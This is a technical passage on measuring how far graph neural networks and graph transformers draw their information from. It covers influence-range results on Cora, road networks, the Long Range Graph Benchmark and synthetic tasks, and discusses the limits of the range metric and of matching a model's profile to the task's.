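| GCNII | 2.76 | 1.79 | 2.60 | 3.62–3.68 |
| GPS | 2.65 | 6.86 | 7.14 | 7.88–8.18 |
| Exphormer | 2.84 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 5.71–7.90 |
| SGFormer | 3.21 | 2.46 | – | 3.75–4.25 |

On Cora, all six models have a range between 2.4 and 3.2 hops, although 16 layers reach nearly every paper in the largest connected component. This is direct evidence that most of the influence on a deep network trained on Cora comes from nearby papers. Every model has a longer range on the road networks.

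The difference is more than five hops for GPS but less than one for GCNII. GCNII has a range of 3.5 hops on ogbn-arxiv, almost as long as on the roads, even though accuracy on ogbn-arxiv gradually falls as models get deeper. It is therefore safer to compare one model's range across datasets than to compare its range on a single dataset with a fixed threshold.

Part of GCN's range on the roads may come from repeated averaging rather than from what it learned. Averaging spreads information like a random walk, in which many steps cancel out. On a square grid, a walk of 16 random steps ends on average 4.5 hops from its start, so averaging alone could account for much of GCN's five or six hops. Measuring the same network before training would provide a baseline.

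Even a perfect formula for the road labels would have a range well below 16, because each label is the length of one route and every road on that route contributes equally. If the route has 16 roads, their average distance from the starting junction is about eight hops. In Paris, GPS has a similar range of 8.18 hops, but its best accuracy (52.1%) is slightly below that of GCN (53.2%), which has a range of 4.86. A model can therefore have about the right range without using the right roads.

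Accuracy on Cora fell with depth in these experiments, so an evaluator choosing by accuracy would not pick the 16-layer models. The range measured in those models may differ from the range of the most accurate one.

### A transformer that could have looked further

Bamberger and colleagues compared a two-layer GCN on Cora with a two-layer graph transformer. The GCN's range stayed at about one hop throughout training. The transformer's range started much longer but fell to about one hop within 25 epochs, when the model reached its highest validation accuracy. The transformer then began to overfit, and its accuracy dropped while its range rose sharply.

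The GCN had only two layers, so its range stayed short whatever it learned. The transformer had no such limit, and its range early in training shows that distant papers affected its outputs. Training then shifted the influence to nearby papers while the predictions improved. This result also counters an objection to measuring range, that graph transformers might have a long range on every task because of how they are built.

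This is better evidence about Cora than a tie between two accuracy scores, but it does not prove that distant papers contain nothing useful. With few labelled papers, a model may not learn which distant ones help, and even at its best the transformer was less accurate than the GCN. GCNII's gains on Cora are also compatible with a short average range, because a model can improve by collecting a little information from many papers a few hops away.

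### Range on the Long Range Graph Benchmark

Bamberger and colleagues measured the range of six models on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, using the tuned settings from the 2023 reassessment. The models were GCN, GINE, GatedGCN, GPS, a transformer without message passing, and a GCN with a virtual node. The table gives the final ranges for GCN and GPS.

| | PascalVOC-SP | Peptides-func |
|---|---|---|
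| Range of GCN | 2.3 hops | 1.0 hops |
| Range of GPS | 9.2 hops | 19.1 hops |
| Average distance between two nodes | 10.7 hops | 20.9 hops |

On PascalVOC-SP, where the task is to label image regions, models with a longer range scored better. The three message-passing networks ended training with a range of two to three hops, and both transformers with a range of around ten. Adding a virtual node to GCN increased its range and clearly improved its score. The range of every model grew during training, mostly in the first few epochs. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the task is long-range to some degree.

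This conclusion is plausible but rests on a correlation among six models that differ in much more than range. GPS, for example, has attention as well as a stronger form of message passing than GCN. Liang and colleagues found that Exphormer, although a graph transformer, had the shortest range of any model they measured on PascalVOC-SP. With only six models, adding one like Exphormer could change the correlation.

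On both peptide tasks, the message-passing networks kept a range of about one hop, and GINE's range on Peptides-struct fell during training. GPS and the pure transformer had much longer ranges and the worst scores. Adding a virtual node lengthened GCN's range but improved its scores little or not at all. These results fit the earlier finding that counts of small chemical fragments are enough for very good scores.

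However, to save computation, Bamberger and colleagues measured only how atoms in the peptides influence one another's representations, before the network averages these representations and passes the result to the prediction head. A range of one hop means that each atom's representation depends mostly on its close surroundings, but the head can still respond to a combination of fragments at opposite ends of the peptide. The results are therefore evidence against a need for long-range message passing, but they don't show whether the final prediction combines information from distant parts of the peptide.

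The ranges of GPS also call for caution because, on both datasets, they are close to the average distance between two nodes, which is what uniform attention would produce. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that GPS may be averaging over the whole graph instead of picking out particular distant nodes. Such averaging could be useless for a peptide even if it helps with an image, where the overall scene is a clue to what each region shows.

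Tori, Bini and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology*, infer that the graph transformers they tested on the peptide graphs had in effect turned into local message-passing networks that ignore long-range interactions. This seems to conflict with the long ranges above. They identified edges to which the transformers gave extremely high attention and removed some of them. Removing high-attention edges that were also bottlenecks increased the loss by about 22% on Peptides-func and 27% on Peptides-struct. Removing other bottleneck edges, or high-attention edges elsewhere, did less damage.

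The pruning experiment supports only part of that inference. It shows that the models rely on certain edges of the original graph, but they could also rely on distant atoms. To show that the transformers ignore distant atoms, Tori and colleagues would have had to block attention between distant pairs of atoms and find that the loss barely changed. The range measurements show that distant atoms affect the representations in GPS, though apparently without improving its predictions.

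### Low homophily is not long-range need

A graph's homophily does not determine whether a model needs information from distant nodes. In a network where every edge joins a buyer to a seller, edge homophily is zero, yet a model can identify a node perfectly from one neighbour, since a node whose neighbour is a seller must be a buyer. London's road network has high homophily, but its labels depend on junctions up to 16 hops away.

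Bamberger and colleagues tested the idea on two graphs with low homophily. In Amazon-Ratings, the nodes are products, the edges join products often bought together, and the model predicts each product's average rating. On average, 38% of a product's neighbours are in the same rating class as the product. In Roman-Empire, the nodes are the words of an encyclopedia article and the classes are grammatical roles. Each graph has more than 22,000 nodes, too many for attention between all pairs of nodes, so the comparison included a GCN, a GCN with a virtual node, and a transformer whose attention covers only direct neighbours.

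The virtual node increased the range, slightly on Amazon-Ratings and considerably on Roman-Empire, but did not improve accuracy on either. Local attention improved accuracy on both, with almost the same range as the GCN. On these two graphs, how a model combined information from its neighbours affected accuracy more than its range did. However, a virtual node gives every node the same summary of the graph, so these results do not rule out a benefit from a few specific distant nodes.

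### When a model's range matches the task's

If a formula gives the correct output for a task, the task has its own range, which can be computed by differentiating the formula just like a model. Bamberger and colleagues checked whether trained models recover this range. They gave each node on a line graph a random number and trained linear GCNs to output the result of five rounds of averaging over neighbours. Although this task uses information from up to five hops away, its range is only 1.33 because repeated averaging gives most weight to nearby nodes.

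Deep enough GCNs came close to both the correct outputs and the correct range. Shallow ones had larger errors and ranges that were too short. A GCN with a virtual node started with a range that was too long, but it shrank towards the correct value as the model learned the task.

A trained model's range reliably matches the task's range only when the model nearly solves the task. A GCN misclassifies about a fifth of Cora's test papers, and the best models for PascalVOC-SP are far from a perfect score. The range of a model that makes this many errors may reflect its architecture as much as the task. Bamberger and colleagues therefore look at how range and performance vary together across several models, and call the result a heuristic.

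Even if a model classified every paper in Cora correctly, its range would show only where that particular model gets its information. Papers that cite each other tend to use similar words, so one model might identify a topic from the paper's own words and another from its neighbours' words. Both could be right every time and still have different ranges. The line-graph experiment avoided this problem because its random numbers were independent, so one node's number gave no information about another's.

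### What sensitivity leaves out

Influence measures how sensitive an output is, but not whether that sensitivity improves the prediction. The long range of GPS on the peptides, for example, does not by itself show that it predicts better. The formula also takes absolute values, so it can count influences that always cancel. Liang and colleagues give the example of an output $x_u - x_w$, where the features of u and w are nearly equal. Each node has an influence of 1, yet the output stays close to zero. They prove that exact cancellation has zero probability in a message-passing layer with random starting weights, but training could still produce something close to it.

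The derivatives also measure only the influence of features. A model can get information from the arrangement of edges too, through each node's number of neighbours or through positional encodings, and the derivatives do not measure this. On Cora, each feature is 1 if the paper contains a given word and 0 if it does not, so a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change that cannot occur in the data.

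An average over nodes can hide a few with a long range. If 95% of the papers in a graph have a range of one hop and 5% have a range of eight, the average is only 1.35 hops, which makes the model look local. An evaluator who wants to know whether any predictions depend on distant papers should report how the range varies across papers, as well as the influence at each distance.

The result also depends on how one measures distance. When Bamberger and colleagues replaced hops with resistance distance, which is shorter when many routes join two nodes, all the ranges on PascalVOC-SP fell below 1, including those of the transformers. The order of the models at the end of training was similar under both measures, but early in training the pure transformer had a much longer range than GINE in hops and about the same range in resistance distance. About 1% of the peptide graphs consist of separate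 pieces with no path between them. Attention can link atoms in different pieces, and Bamberger and colleagues set the distance between such atoms to zero, which slightly understates the range of transformers.

### Comparing influence with what the task requires

In *Reachability is not enough* (September 2026), Bianchi addresses several of these limits by comparing a model's influence at each distance with the influence that the task calls for. The model's side of the comparison is its realised profile, the share of influence that comes from each distance. The realised range $R_q$ is the smallest number of hops r at which these shares, added up from the node itself outwards, reach a chosen level q:

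$$s_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_r \ge q$$

where $s_h$ is the share that comes from nodes exactly h hops away. In the example with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the 90% range, written $R_{90}$, is one hop, while $R_{95}$ is five.

For classification, Bianchi measures influence on the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score, so a change that raises all scores equally does not count. For discrete features, the method replaces a node's features with other valid values and records how much the margin changes. This would suit Cora's word features better than a derivative does.

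The target profile comes from the task's formula where one exists. A model can fail to match it for four reasons. Its architecture may not reach far enough, it may run too few steps of a process that needs many, it may have learned to use the wrong distances, or rounding errors may distort the calculation.

Even a perfect match between the profiles would not show that the model uses the right nodes, because the profiles combine all nodes at the same distance. Bianchi therefore adds interventions, changing the relevant node to check that the prediction changes accordingly and changing irrelevant nodes to check that it stays the same.

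### Failures within reach

The first set of experiments used a copying task on a path. A marked source node holds one of five labels, and the model must output that label at a marked query node. Three other nodes hold distractor labels. Bianchi trained ten models on source distances of 2 to 10 hops and tested them at up to 40 hops. On new graphs, all the models scored at least 99.6% at every training distance, except a control that cannot pass messages and one GNN that never learned the task.

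The table shows the accuracy of six of the models at distances longer than those used in training. Random guessing would score 20%. Stable-ChebNet is a stabilised form of ChebNet, MP-SSM repeats the same local update 20 times, and Tikhonov solves a system of equations that links all the nodes.

| Model | Reach | 11 hops | 15 hops | 20 hops | 21 hops | 40 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | 20 hops | 54.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
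| MP-SSM | 20 hops | 96.7% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 hops | 100% | 99.7% | 95.4% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Tikhonov | whole graph | 100% | 97.7% | 30.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| GPS | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRIT | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stable-ChebNet fails exactly where its reach ends. GatedGCN has the same reach but loses the signal soon after the longest training distance. Tikhonov loses it by 24 hops, although its equations cover the whole graph. Counting layers would not have predicted the failure of GatedGCN or Tikhonov.

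At 15 hops, changing the source's label did not change GatedGCN's answer. When Bianchi moved the query to within 2 to 10 hops of the source, keeping the graph the same size, every model that had learned the task copied correctly again, so distance caused the failure, not the larger test graphs. MP-SSM's answer at 15 hops followed the source no more often than chance, but changing the distractors altered it about half the time.

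### A longer range can mean a larger error

A second task required every node to output a weighted average of random numbers from the whole graph, with weights that decline slowly with distance. The target adds up the results of every possible number of averaging steps,

$$Y = (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\alpha^k S^k X$$

where $X$ holds the random numbers, $S$ averages over direct neighbours and α is 0.995. The test graphs were paths and ladders of 80 and 120 nodes. Error in the table is the squared error as a share of the target's squared size.

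| Model | $R_{90}$ in hops | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPS without attention | 3.7 | 0.542 |
| GatedGCN, 5 layers | 4.2 | 0.458 |
| GatedGCN, 20 layers | 10.1 | 0.126 |
| Stable-ChebNet | 13.8 | 0.023 |
| Tikhonov | 18.8 | 0.0003 |
| Tikhonov, solver stopped early | 38.8 | 0.240 |
| GPS | 48.0 | 0.265 |

Error falls as the range grows to about 19 hops, then rises again. Tikhonov nearly solves the task, so its range should be close to the task's own. GPS reaches too far, with 38.5% of its influence coming from nodes more than 20 hops away. Its error is more than ten times that of Stable-ChebNet, which cannot reach beyond 20 hops. Stopping Tikhonov's equation solver after five steps instead of 30 made its predictions much worse and doubled its range, an increase due purely to numerical error.

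The best model also changed with the weighting rule. GatedGCN had the lowest error when the target was an average over nodes within two hops, while GRIT did best when the weights were inversely proportional to distance. As on ECHO and the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a model that did well on one kind of long-range dependence did not necessarily do well on another.

Bianchi also explains why message-passing networks can need many layers to fit long-range targets. If each layer averages with nonnegative weights, information spreads like a random walk, so doubling the range takes about four times as many layers. With filters that combine positive and negative weights, such as ChebNet's, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the range.

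### Errors that an average hides

A low average error can coexist with complete failure at a distance. To detect this, Bianchi measures the error only over nodes more than $r_0$ hops away:

$$E_{\text{tail}} = \frac{\sum_{u:\,d(u,v)>r_0}\lVert\hat K_{vu}-K_{vu}\rVert^2}{\sum_{u:\,d(u,v)>r_0}\lVert K_{vu}\rVert^2}$$

Here $K_{vu}$ is the effect u should have on v, and $\hat K_{vu}$ is the effect it has in the model. A model that ignores all distant nodes scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0.

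On a version of the weighted-average task that used only paths, nodes more than 20 hops away accounted for less than 2% of the target's squared response. A Chebyshev filter with a reach of 20 hops had an overall error of 2.75%, but its tail error was 1 because it captured none of those distant effects. A model that solved the equations exactly had a tail error of 0.00002.

A model's range can also stay nearly the same when its error grows. When Bianchi reran trained models with less precise arithmetic, Stable-ChebNet's outputs changed by 17.8% and its error rose from about 0.02 to 0.10, but its $R_{90}$ barely changed. Evaluators therefore need to report the range together with the error.

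The same problem appears with real molecules, in the test where models pick which of two atoms with identical surroundings has the larger charge. A three-layer GatedGCN, which uses information only from within three bonds of each atom, had a lower average error on atomic charges than four models with a much longer reach. But it picked the right atom in only 50.7% of the matched pairs, while those four models, given the complete molecules, used the more distant atoms to pick correctly in 57% to 62%.

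Only some of these measurements are possible on Cora. No formula gives the correct topic of a paper, so there is no target profile or tail error to calculate. An evaluator can still report $R_{90}$ and the influence at each distance, before and after training, along with the results of the masking test proposed for sanitised splits.
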